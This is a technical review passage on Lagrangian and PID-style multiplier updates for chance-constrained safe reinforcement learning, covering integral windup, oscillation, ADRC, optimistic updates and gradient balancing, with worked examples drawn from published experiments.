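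One experiment compared SPIL with two proportional-only penalty methods and an integral-only Lagrangian method, averaging five runs of each. Neither penalty method met either safety requirement. The one with a weight of K_P = 12 earned more reward than SPIL by violating the constraint, and the one with K_P = 80 oscillated. The Lagrangian method largely met both requirements but oscillated when the requirement was 90%. SPIL met both without periodic oscillation and earned the most reward of the methods that met them.

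The Lagrangian method used K_I = 18, the best of the values tried, while SPIL used 0.6. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier conference paper on the same method, reports that the Lagrangian method performed terribly with K_I = 0.6. Slowing the multiplier was therefore not enough by itself on this task. SPIL can use a small K_I because its proportional term responds to early violations without adding to the sum.

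In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of integral separation. They selected five random seeds whose initial policies were safe less than half the time, and trained each policy to the 99.9% requirement with and without separation. Without it, the sum rose sharply and the policy soon became 100% safe. The sum then fell very slowly, so the policy stayed over-cautious and earned little reward for a long time. With separation, the sum did not overshoot, and the policy earned more reward while still meeting the requirement. Both versions included the proportional term, which therefore does not prevent windup on its own.

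This is direct evidence that windup causes over-conservatism, but it comes from five hand-picked starting points on one simple task. Failures were also unusually easy to measure, because Peng and colleagues had a model of the cars' motion and could estimate safety from 4,096 simulated drives per update. At a failure limit of 0.001, a batch of that size contains about four failures on average. Collecting it with a real car would take about four and a half hours of driving per update.

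Their test of other settings is less informative about windup because they ran it with a 90% safety requirement, and a safe policy unwinds the sum 100 times as fast at 90% as at 99.9%. Changing K_P, K_I or the partial factor of 0.3 kept average safety between 88.2% and 91.6%, although 6 of the 13 settings fell slightly short of 90%. They did not vary the two thresholds at which K_S changes. They also trained a wheeled robot in simulation to avoid a moving obstacle with 99% probability. The real robot avoided the obstacle in all five test scenarios and kept the required distance most of the time, but five scenarios are far too few to check a 99% requirement.

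A main drawback of integral separation is that the proportional term must reduce the violation to 0.2 on its own before the sum begins to grow. With K_P = 15, that term provides a multiplier of only 3 when the violation is 0.2. If a task needs a larger penalty to reach that level, training can settle at a violation above 0.2 with the sum still switched off.

Separation also slows the multiplier's rise when λ needs to be large. For the robot at the ledge, λ* was 297 at d = 0.001. With K_I = 0.6, the sum would have to reach 495. Separation limits each increase in the sum to 0.06 (30% of a violation of 0.2), so reaching 495 would take at least 8,250 updates. A larger K_I would shorten the climb, but any excess in the sum would then add more to λ. Separation does not make λ fall faster once the sum has grown too large. At d = 0.001 and K_I = 0.6, each safe update still lowers the integral part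 of λ by only 0.0006.

### Letting old violations fade

Another approach is to give old violations less weight as training continues. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replace the sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w((J_C − d) − I)

where w is a constant between 0 and 1. Each update multiplies the influence of all earlier violations by 1 − w, so a violation from n updates ago counts for (1 − w)^n as much as the latest one. With w = 0.05, the 20 unsafe updates in the example leave an average of about 0.13. It returns to zero after 96 safe updates.

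The drawback is that the weighted average decays to zero when the policy is exactly at its limit, even if the multiplier is correct. An ordinary sum would stay constant, so it could hold λ at λ* with no violation. With the weighted average, λ stays at λ* only if the policy keeps violating the constraint by λ*/(K_P + K_I), which is 0.19 when K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6 and λ* = 3. Reducing this violation to 0.001 would require K_P + K_I = 3,000, and an early violation of 0.4 could then raise λ to as much as 1,200. In the long run, the method therefore behaves like a smoothed version of the plain penalty method.

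Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of updating λ on a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards. Proportional control alone earned little reward, which they attribute to a persistent error of this kind. An ordinary PID controller, which adds damping terms to the sum, often violated the constraint and earned erratic rewards. The version with the weighted average satisfied the constraint and earned a good reward.

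This result is weak evidence about limits near zero, because their cost limit was 25 per episode. With that limit, a policy with no cost subtracts 25 from an ordinary sum in one update, while a policy with a cost of 45 adds only 20. The sum can therefore fall as fast as it rises, and the asymmetry that causes severe windup is missing. Unlike their formula, their pseudocode updates the average only when the current violation is larger than the average, so the average can never fall. Implementing the formula instead would let old violations fade.

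### Resetting the multiplier

A more drastic remedy is to set λ to zero as soon as the policy satisfies the constraint. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues introduced this method, called dual restarts, in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022). They used it for a different problem, training neural networks with a limit on the share of active units. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier with at most 30% of its units active. Without restarts, the multiplier was so large when the network reached 30% that training kept removing units. Restarts allowed training to return to improving accuracy.

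Resetting λ to zero is justified for a fixed policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, because λ = 0 minimizes the Lagrangian for that policy. But the policy changes in response to the new multiplier. If it satisfied the constraint only because of the penalty, removing the penalty leads it to violate the constraint again, and λ has to grow back from zero.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues acknowledge that restarts may lead to slight violations. When they trained larger networks on ImageNet, the share of active units ended 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points above the target. A network with slightly too many active units is still usable, but in a survival problem each return to violation means more crashes.

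Sohrabi and colleagues argue that restarts are unsuitable for constrained problems in general, because they depend on knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. Noisy measurements, rounding errors or a brief period of compliance can all trigger a reset at the wrong time. They show this on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. The points closest to the boundary are exactly at their limits and need positive multipliers. With restarts, training did not converge to the correct values.

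Rare failures make the measurement problem worse. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and a policy fails with probability 0.002. A batch of 100 episodes contains no failures 82% of the time, and each such batch resets λ to zero. Even if the failure probability is 0.01, ten times the limit, 37% of batches reset λ. With batches of 4,096 episodes, as in Peng and colleagues' simulation, a policy that fails with probability 0.002 still triggers a reset about 9% of the time.

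The table below compares the four rules on the same 20 unsafe updates, followed by perfectly safe updates. It shows the sums and averages before scaling by K_I.

| Rule | Value when the policy becomes safe | Safe updates to return to zero at d = 0.001 | After failures stop at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 5 | 5,000 | Never falls |
| Integral separation | 0.275 | 275 | Never falls |
| Weighted average, w = 0.05 | 0.13 | 96 | Fades towards zero |
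| Reset | 5 | 1 | Drops to zero at once |

At d = 0, integral separation makes the sum grow less but cannot make it fall, because the violation is never negative. The weighted average and the reset let λ fall, but they can bring back failures that training had eliminated. In a problem with a finite threshold penalty p*, the agent avoids failure only while λ is above p*. Without failures, a weighted average with w = 0.05 halves about every 14 updates, so λ soon drops below p* and failing becomes worthwhile again. A reset has the same effect after a single batch without failures.

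## Oscillation and PID control of the multiplier

A limit close to zero makes the multiplier λ fall much more slowly than it rises. At looser limits, λ can fall about as fast as it rises, which makes the cost and the multiplier oscillate. The policy then alternates between too risky and too cautious.

### How the cycle arises

Suppose the policy's cost starts above the limit. λ rises, and the policy becomes safer. When the cost falls to the limit, λ stops rising, but it is at its highest and well above the right value λ*, so training keeps pushing the cost down. With the cost below the limit, λ starts to fall. The cost is at its lowest when λ passes λ*. As λ falls further, the policy takes more risk and the cost rises. λ is at its lowest when the cost crosses the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

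λ therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. The violation sets how fast λ changes, so λ is highest when the violation passes through zero, not when the violation is largest. In a cycle of 100 updates, λ peaks about 25 updates after the cost. Stooke and colleagues found this lag while training a simulated four-legged robot, and they describe it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

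Averaging learning curves over several runs can hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged curves looked stable, but within a single run the robot switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the optimum, so the final policy may be far from it. Averaging the neural networks' weights doesn't help, because a network with averaged weights does not behave like the average of the networks.

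### The oscillator equation

Platt and Barr derived an equation for this motion in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the policy has a single parameter x. Let f(x) = −J be the negative return and g(x) = J_C − d the violation. Training changes x and λ at these rates:

dx/dt = −f′ − λg′

dλ/dt = αg

Here t is training time, α is the multiplier's step size, and a prime means the derivative with respect to x. The equations treat the constraint as g = 0, which is appropriate while λ is positive. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time and substituting the second gives

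d²x/dt² + (f″ + λg″) dx/dt + αgg′ = 0

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The forcing term, αgg′, acts like the spring and pulls the policy back towards the limit. The damping term, (f″ + λg″) dx/dt, acts like friction. With many parameters, the bracketed factor becomes a matrix. Platt and Barr showed that if this matrix is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction, training settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate first.

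The damping comes from curvature. Suppose x is the failure probability, so that g = x − d and g′ = 1. If the return rises linearly with x, f″ and g″ are both zero, so there is no damping and the cycle never dies out. If each extra unit of risk adds less return than the one before, as in J = Rx − ax²/2, then f″ = a and the oscillations shrink. A slow enough multiplier, with α at most a²/4 (0.01 when a = 0.2), prevents oscillation in this example, which is consistent with the two timescales that the convergence proofs require.

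In the frictionless case, a faster multiplier (larger α) makes the cost steadier but makes the policy's learning objective change more. If the violation starts at v and λ starts at a distance e from λ*, the cost swings by √(v² + e²/α) on either side of the limit, and λ swings by √(αv² + e²) on either side of λ*. With d = 0.5, v = 0.2 and e = 0.02, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cuts the swing in cost from 0.28 to 0.20 but increases the swing in λ from 0.028 to 0.20.

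### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual update with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After each batch of episodes, it makes four calculations:

Δ = J_C − d

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The first line gives the current violation, and the second gives the rise in cost since the previous measurement, counting any fall as zero. The third updates the running sum. The last combines all three, weighted by constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called the gains. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

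The proportional term, K_P Δ, starts to shrink as soon as the violation does, while the running sum keeps growing until the violation reaches zero. Adding the proportional term therefore makes λ peak earlier and reduces the lag. In the oscillator equation, a proportional gain of β adds βg′², which is never negative, to the friction. In the straight-line example, this raises the friction from 0 to β, and the oscillation disappears once β reaches 2√α, or 0.2 when α is 0.01.

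The integral term, K_I I, is still necessary, because only the running sum can hold λ at λ* without a continuing violation.

The derivative term, K_D D, responds when the cost is rising, so it can raise λ before the cost exceeds the limit. The second line clips D at zero so that the term resists increases in cost without slowing decreases. Without clipping, D would be negative whenever the cost fell, and a rapid improvement in safety would lower λ while the policy was still over the limit.

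An unclipped derivative term acts like extra mass on the spring, so the policy responds more slowly to the spring and the friction. It also adds a force that depends on the curvature of the cost, and Stooke and colleagues warn that this may cause instability. Measured costs are noisy, so in their experiments they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages, and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

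### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in 2020 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena to reach goals or press buttons. The robots ranged from a point-like vehicle to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but does not end the episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. The main comparisons used cost limits of 25 to 200 per episode. The base algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method that restricts how much each update can change the policy.

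The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the tasks. In the task where the walker had to press buttons, adding a proportional gain of K_P = 1 to an integral gain of K_I = 0.01 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I widely on four tasks, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and added up the violations over each training run. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. At larger K_I, the integral term dominated the proportional term.

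Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations in cost smaller and faster until they vanished, but it lowered the return. With K_I = 0.1 on the button task, the weight on the cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, so the policy often learned almost entirely from the reward or almost entirely from the cost. This resembles the frictionless example, in which a faster multiplier steadied the cost but made λ swing more. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

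The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another. With derivative control, the cost rose towards the new limit more gradually.

These gains do not transfer automatically to other tasks. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ* also grows tenfold, and all the gains must do the same to keep training unchanged. Stooke and colleagues avoided this retuning by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient.

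### Regular cycles and long excursions

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary Lagrangian method cycled at a required safety of 90%. This is compatible with Moskovitz and colleagues' view that extreme limits seldom cause oscillation, because a failure limit of 0.1 still allows λ to fall considerably. At that limit, the largest possible increase in λ per update is 9 times the largest decrease, compared with 999 times at d = 0.001.

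In the earlier example of 20 unsafe updates, λ reached 5 with a step size of 1. If λ* is 2, λ takes 30 safe updates to fall back to it at d = 0.1. The risky and cautious phases then have similar lengths, and a run of a few hundred updates can contain several cycles. At d = 0.001, the same fall takes 3,000 safe updates. A run that stopped after 1,000 of them would end with λ still at 4, and its learning curve would show a single rise followed by a slow decline.

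The oscillator equation describes such a run poorly because it lets the cost swing as far below the limit as above it. When the cost has almost no room to fall below the limit, there is almost no restoring force on the safe side, so the policy makes a long, one-sided swing toward caution.

The effect of λ returning to λ* depends on the problem. For the robot choosing its distance from a ledge, the best margin changes gradually with λ. Since λ is falling very slowly by then, the policy can keep up, and the failure probability can rise smoothly to the limit. In a problem with a threshold penalty p*, failing can suddenly become worthwhile when λ drops below p*. If half the episodes in the next batch fail, λ rises by about 0.5, and at d = 0.001 it takes about 500 safe updates to undo that. Training then produces a sawtooth, with short bursts of failure between long periods of caution. At d =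 0, λ never falls, so a second burst of this kind doesn't occur.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that earlier tests on the Real-World RL Suite, a common set of constrained control tasks, used extreme limits because the researchers who set them wanted to avoid oscillation. Good performance on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents oscillation. To test for that, Moskovitz and colleagues assembled five other tasks with limits that made standard agents oscillate.

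### What PID control can do for a survival constraint

Once a policy is perfectly safe and stays so, its cost is constant. The violation is then −d and the derivative term is zero, so the PID rule gives

λ = K_I I − K_P d

With K_P = 1 and d = 0.001, the proportional term lowers λ by only 0.001. The running sum supplies almost all of λ, and it also falls by only 0.001 per update. Damping resists changes in cost, so it does not reduce a large multiplier left over from earlier failures. Integral windup can therefore continue under PID control, as it did when Peng and colleagues used a proportional term without integral separation.

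PID control can still reduce the damage, because its proportional and derivative terms raise λ at once while the policy is unsafe. This may end the violations sooner and leave a smaller sum. If failures return later, the same terms respond before the sum grows.

Rare failures make this response unreliable. Each update in Stooke and colleagues' experiments used about 13,000 steps, equivalent to 13 full episodes. If a policy fails in one episode out of 1,000, about 99% of batches that size contain no failures, and a batch with a single failure shows a failure rate of nearly 8%. With K_P = 1, that failure adds only about 0.08 to λ, which hardly matters for the robot at the ledge, whose λ* was 297. With K_P = 1,000, it adds about 76. Smoothing spreads this jump over many updates, but also delays the response to a real loss of safety.

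When the limit d is 0, the sum in the integral term still never falls. Setting K_I to zero removes this term, but then the penalty disappears as soon as the failures stop. PID control is therefore most useful when the limit is loose enough for the policy to move well below it.

### Optimistic updates for both sides

PID control changes only the multiplier's update, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues also changed the policy's update. They first considered a game in which one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. With ordinary gradient steps, the pair (x, y) moves at right angles to the line joining it to the solution, so each step ends slightly further away. With a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

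An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This adds the latest change in the gradient, as a rough prediction of the next change, and bends the path inwards. For the multiplier, the rule is

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(2J_C − previous J_C − d))

Over many updates, the changes in cost add up to the latest cost minus the first. Apart from the clipping at zero, this half of the method is therefore equivalent to a proportional-integral controller with K_P = K_I = η.

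On the policy side, the agent keeps a copy of the previous critic. It doubles the current critic's estimate of each action's value and subtracts the previous estimate, which used the previous multiplier. If λ has just risen, this gives extra weight to the cost, as though λ had already risen again. Both critics must evaluate the same experience, or the difference between them would reflect the change in data as well as the change in policy.

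Moskovitz and colleagues proved that when both sides use optimistic updates with a small enough step size, the final policy and multiplier converge to a solution, and so do their averages. They also proved that optimistic updates on only one side are not always enough, because in the xy game an optimistic player facing an ordinary one only circles the solution.

This result does not rule out PID control, which can use a larger proportional gain. If both players take small steps of size η in the xy game, and the y player uses proportional-integral control with K_I = η, the path spirals inwards when K_P > η. An optimistic multiplier has K_P = η, which roughly cancels the outward drift but does not reverse it. The convergence proof is also limited to problems where training can represent the policy by how often it visits each state and action. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they lack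 a comparable theory for neural networks.

The optimistic method, ReLOAD, greatly reduced the oscillations in tests. In a game of catching falling balls with a limit on time spent on the left of the screen, the ordinary method either stayed too long on the left or ignored the balls that fell there. ReLOAD learned to wait on the right until the last moment. On the height-limited walking task, it produced a kneeling walk that satisfied the limit. Over eight random seeds on each of the five oscillating tasks, it had the highest average score, after a penalty for violations, with both base algorithms tested.

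The comparison with PID is less convincing. They used K_P = 0.95 and K_D = 0.9 and attributed these values to Stooke and colleagues. In that paper, 0.95 and 0.9 are the smoothing factors for the proportional and derivative terms, while the proportional gains in the main experiments were 0.25 and 1. A better-tuned PID controller might have performed better.

Optimism also does little to reduce windup. In the example of 20 unsafe updates followed by safe ones, the extra term lowers the accumulated multiplier from 5 to about 4.5. At d = 0.001, the multiplier would still take about 4,500 safe updates to return to zero.

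### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used a different controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). (This is not the group that replaced the running sum with a weighted average.) ADRC treats all influences on the cost other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's own learning, as one disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent changes in cost and adjusts λ to cancel it.

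The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target. The target starts at the policy's current cost and approaches d smoothly, without oscillating, at a rate set by a constant c. This avoids the large violations that make λ surge at the start of training.

After some algebra, the disturbance estimate disappears as a separate quantity. What remains is a PID rule that measures violations from the moving target, along with a small correction for the target's acceleration. The gains depend on two tuning constants, k_p and k_d, and on the speed of the disturbance estimate, ω:

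K_P = k_p + ωk_d

K_I = ωk_p

K_D = k_d + ω

The algorithm adjusts ω during training based on how abruptly the cost has been changing. With a fixed target and suitable constants, the rule is identical to ordinary PID control.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three kinds of multiplier update across four base algorithms, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows how much of training violated this limit on a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals among hazards.

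| Base algorithm | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row of the table, but the improvement was small for DDPG and TD3, which reuse data from earlier policies. The improvement for TD3 was larger on a second task, where a car pushes a box. Its violation rate there fell from 70.5% with PID to 40.6% with ADRC. Results also varied a lot between runs. For PPO in the table, the standard deviations were about 25 percentage points with PID and 22 with ADRC.

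Both parts of the controller, the moving target and the adjustable ω, seem to help. In a separate test with PPO on the racing task, the full method was in violation 33% of the time. This rose to 65% without the moving target and 54% without the adjustable ω. PID was in violation 79% of the time.

Stronger control may account for part of ADRC's advantage over PID. The PID baseline used K_I = 0.01, while ADRC's integral gain would be 0.1 if ω were 1. ADRC also needs tuning. Changing k_p from 0.01 to 1 raised its violation rate on the racing task from 20% to 70%, though this was still below the PID baseline's rate.

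For a survival constraint, the moving target addresses windup more directly than ordinary PID control does. In the example of 20 unsafe updates, a target with c = 0.1 would stay at or just above the falling failure rate, so the running sum would remain near zero instead of reaching 5. In practice, the failure rate might fall more slowly because λ would be smaller. A safe policy can also reduce the sum quickly while the target is still high. With a target of 0.2, for example, each perfectly safe update subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.001.

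This advantage ends when the target reaches d, after which new failures can cause windup as before. Zhang and colleagues' stability analysis doesn't establish how serious this is, because it doesn't fully cover what happens when λ reaches zero or its upper cap. Their experiments also used accumulated cost with a limit of 25, where windup is much less one-sided.

### Squared penalties and diffusion policies

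An augmented Lagrangian can also add damping, without changing the multiplier's update, by including in the policy's objective a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. In the policy gradient, this adds c(J_C − d) to the weight λ, where c sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues used the same correction. It acts much like proportional control, and Stooke and colleagues point out that it adds the same kind of friction, cg′², to the oscillator equation. But it also adds cgg″, which can be negative and cancel some of that friction.

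*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion policy can represent several separate good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. In the paper's method, ALGD, the gradient of the Lagrangian guides each refinement step. If λ swings, the guidance changes too, and the policy may keep choosing actions with both high reward and high cost.

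ALGD applies the squared penalty to the predicted cost of each action. Near the limit, this adds upward curvature to the function that guides the refinement, so the steps lead more steadily towards safe actions. Cheng and colleagues compared diffusion policies with and without the penalty. With it, λ fluctuated much less and the policies reached the safety limit sooner. Across Safety Gym tasks and a set of speed-limited robots, ALGD stayed within the cost limits while earning competitive rewards.

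The squared penalty alone does not explain these results. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added it to SAC, a standard method whose policy chooses actions from a bell curve. They attribute this to the bell curve, which cannot fit a complicated set of safe and rewarding actions.

They also state that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is a standard result when the penalty applies to the average cost of a policy that is exactly at its limit. But ALGD applies the penalty to individual actions, whose predicted costs may differ from the limit even when the average does not. If λ* is positive, an action whose predicted cost is v above the limit incurs an extra penalty of cv²/2. For example, with c = 10 and a limit of d = 0.001, an action with a predicted failure probability of 0.5 incurs an extra penalty of about 1.2. The policy can therefore avoid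 occasional risky actions more strongly than the original constraint requires.

In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, λ eventually fell to zero under the augmented Lagrangian, so no large multiplier remained to make the policy over-cautious. Their Safety Gym tasks, however, limit costs that build up over many steps. At a failure limit near zero, the squared penalty, like Wu and colleagues' correction, would reduce a large multiplier only slightly unless c were very large.

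## How a large multiplier displaces the task reward

The multiplier λ reaches the agent only through the policy update, which moves the network's parameters along

∇J − λ∇J_C

∇J points in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, and ∇J_C in the direction that raises the failure probability fastest. A large λ lengthens the term λ∇J_C. Whether the agent stops learning the task depends on how long that term is relative to ∇J and on how the algorithm limits the size of the combined step.

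### Measuring dominance

The survival term dominates when the ratio

D = λ‖∇J_C‖ / ‖∇J‖

is much larger than 1, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If D is above 1, the reward can turn the update away from the direction that reduces risk fastest by at most arcsin(1/D). That is 30 degrees for D = 2, 5.7 degrees for D = 10 and 0.57 degrees for D = 100.

A large λ does not prove dominance. At an optimum where the failure limit restricts the policy, the two terms cancel, so ∇J = λ*∇J_C and D is 1, even if λ* is in the thousands. For the robot choosing its distance m from a ledge, extra margin costs reward at a rate of 1 and reduces risk at a rate of φ(m), so D = λφ(m). With λ fixed at 297, the right value for d = 0.001, the ratio depends on where the robot is:

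| Margin m | Failure probability | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 16 |
| 3.09 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.04 |

The survival term dominates near the ledge, where it should, and has little effect far from it. Where failure has become impossible, ∇J_C is zero, so the reward alone sets the direction of the update, whatever the value of λ.

A designer can measure D by computing the two gradients separately on the same episodes, averaging each over many batches, and then comparing their lengths. The averaging is needed because noise makes both gradients look longer than they are. A large D does little harm when the two gradients point in similar directions. For example, if a robot earns reward only while it is upright, the changes that raise its return are largely the ones that prevent falls.

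A cost term can also dominate when λ is small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models, runs the policy several times from the same starting point. It scores each run by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that this division can distort the multipliers. If the algorithm first mixes reward and costs and then divides by the standard deviation of the mixture, σ_S, the effective weight on a standardized cost is λσ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of that cost. Changing one multiplier changes σ_S, and with it the weight of every other term. They instead standardize the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same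 for robot policies built on vision-language models.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders on a ten-by-ten grid where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent had to keep its battery charged. Each constraint allowed a violation rate of 1%. When the algorithm mixed first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards the 1% limit. On a driving benchmark, mixing first caused the opposite error. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area took nearly all the available weight, yet the policy missed that constraint's target and kept making progress along the route. In both cases, the size of the multiplier poorly reflected the real balance between the task reward and the constraints.

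Separate standardization amplifies rare failures. In a group of 16 runs with one failure, σ_C is about 0.24, so dividing by it roughly quadruples the effective multiplier. A group without failures gives no cost signal.

### Step size with and without rescaling

If the algorithm applies the combined gradient without rescaling it, the step grows with λ. Suppose the robot has a margin of 1, λ is 297 and the learning rate is 0.1. The combined gradient is about 71, so one update moves the margin from 1 to about 8.1. The survival gradient is practically zero there, and the reward narrows the margin by only 0.1 per update, so returning to a margin of 3.09 takes at least 50 updates. In a neural network, a jump this large can also damage behaviour unrelated to the ledge. Stooke and colleagues warn that a large λ can change the parameters too much at once and destabilize learning.

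They therefore divide the whole gradient by 1 + λ, as Peng and colleagues do, and use this rescaling for their ordinary Lagrangian baselines as well. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the update becomes

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C

The share u always lies between 0 and 1, so the step can no longer grow without limit. The reward's share shrinks instead:

| λ | Survival share u | Reward share 1 − u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
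| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| 297 | 0.997 | 0.0034 (1/298) |
| 202,000 | 0.999995 | 0.000005 |

Rescaling divides both terms by the same number, so it leaves D unchanged, but it slows the agent's recovery from excessive caution. If the robot's margin is 1 unit too wide, the rescaled reward term narrows it by at most 0.1/298, or about 0.0003, per update, so the correction takes at least about 3,000 updates if λ stays at 297. The unscaled method needs at least 10. Rescaling therefore keeps each step stable, but the reward gradient hardly moves the policy, even though it points the right way.

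Optimizers such as Adam divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which partly undoes the rescaling. But they adjust only the sum of the reward and survival gradients, so they cannot restore the reward's share while the survival gradient is large.

A large or fast-changing λ also affects the critic. If a single critic learns to predict reward minus λ times cost, every change in λ makes its predictions out of date. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by training separate critics for reward and cost and combining their outputs using the current λ.

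### Bounded weights and balanced gradients

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with the reward and the cost in opposite roles. The agents had to reach a minimum level of task reward while using as little control effort as possible, so λ multiplied the reward, and a large λ displaced the effort cost. An untrained agent cannot do the task, so λ can grow very large before the constraint is satisfied. The combined action values then also become large, which tends to destabilize methods that train a policy from a critic.

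They replaced the sum with a weighted average, using the shares u and 1 − u, and capped λ so that the displaced term always keeps a minimum share ε. They also started λ at its cap, so training concentrated on the task first and on saving effort later. This order suits their problem because an agent can exceed a reward floor by enough to bring λ down again. Under a survival constraint, the same starting point would put survival first, and λ could hardly fall, because a failure limit near zero leaves little room to do better than the constraint requires. The minimum share also restricts how safe the policy can become. If ε is 1%, λ cannot exceed 99, and the robot at the ledge would choose a margin of 2.71 and fall about 3.4 times as often as a failure limit of 0.001 allows.

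When Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, they used this update:

(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C, with β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The survival term is now λ times as long as the reward term, so the multiplier equals the dominance ratio. For the robot at its best margin, β is 297 and the right multiplier is 1. The two terms are then equally long, and the reward has half of the weight instead of 1/298.

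To test this, they trained a point-like robot to reach goals under a cost limit of 25, with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without balancing, the three learning curves differed greatly, and with the largest rewards λ had not reached its final value by the end of training. With balancing, the curves were nearly identical. Other tasks and controller settings gave similar results.

These tests establish that balancing removes the effect of reward scale. They provide little evidence about tight survival limits, where balancing could make excessive caution worse. Normally the survival gradient shrinks as the policy becomes safer, so an oversized λ produces a margin that is too wide but finite. Multiplying by β cancels this shrinkage. In the ledge example, the balanced update widens the margin whenever λ is above 1, however far the robot already is from the ledge. If windup has left λ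 at 5, then with d = 0.001 and a multiplier step size of 1, λ takes 4,000 perfectly safe updates to fall to 1, and the margin widens with each one. Batches without failures are also a problem because β divides by the length of the estimate of ∇J_C, and in such batches that estimate may be zero or consist only of critic error.

### Learning rates that follow the multiplier

For plain gradient steps, dividing the objective by 1 + λ is the same as dividing the policy's learning rate by 1 + λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the learning rate should depend on λ. In their tests on a simulated car task with λ held fixed, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1 but worse at λ = 5.

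Their analysis starts from how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. If this rate of change is at most L_R for the reward and L_C for the cost, it is at most L(λ) = L_R + λL_C for the combined objective. A gradient that changes quickly is reliable only over a short distance, so a larger λ calls for a shorter step. Chen and colleagues derived two upper bounds on the error left after each policy update. The learning rates that minimize them are

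1 / (2L(λ)) and μ / (2L(λ)²)

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the objective. The first rate falls in proportion to 1/λ when λ is large, and the second in proportion to 1/λ². The derivation assumes that the objective is bowl-shaped everywhere, which they acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning, though it may hold near a local optimum.

Estimating L(λ) and μ takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues instead used the rates 0.001/(λ + 3) and 0.015/(λ + 6)², with the same constants on four tasks and a cost limit of 10. With PPO as the base algorithm, both rules beat all four constant rates on two tasks and matched the best constant rate on the other two. Both rules were also less sensitive to tuning. When Chen and colleagues scaled the settings between 0.2 and 4 times their original values on one task, the standard deviation of the average return was about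 41 for constant rates and about 15 for the adaptive rules. However, the 1/λ rule's average cost was 11, slightly over the limit.

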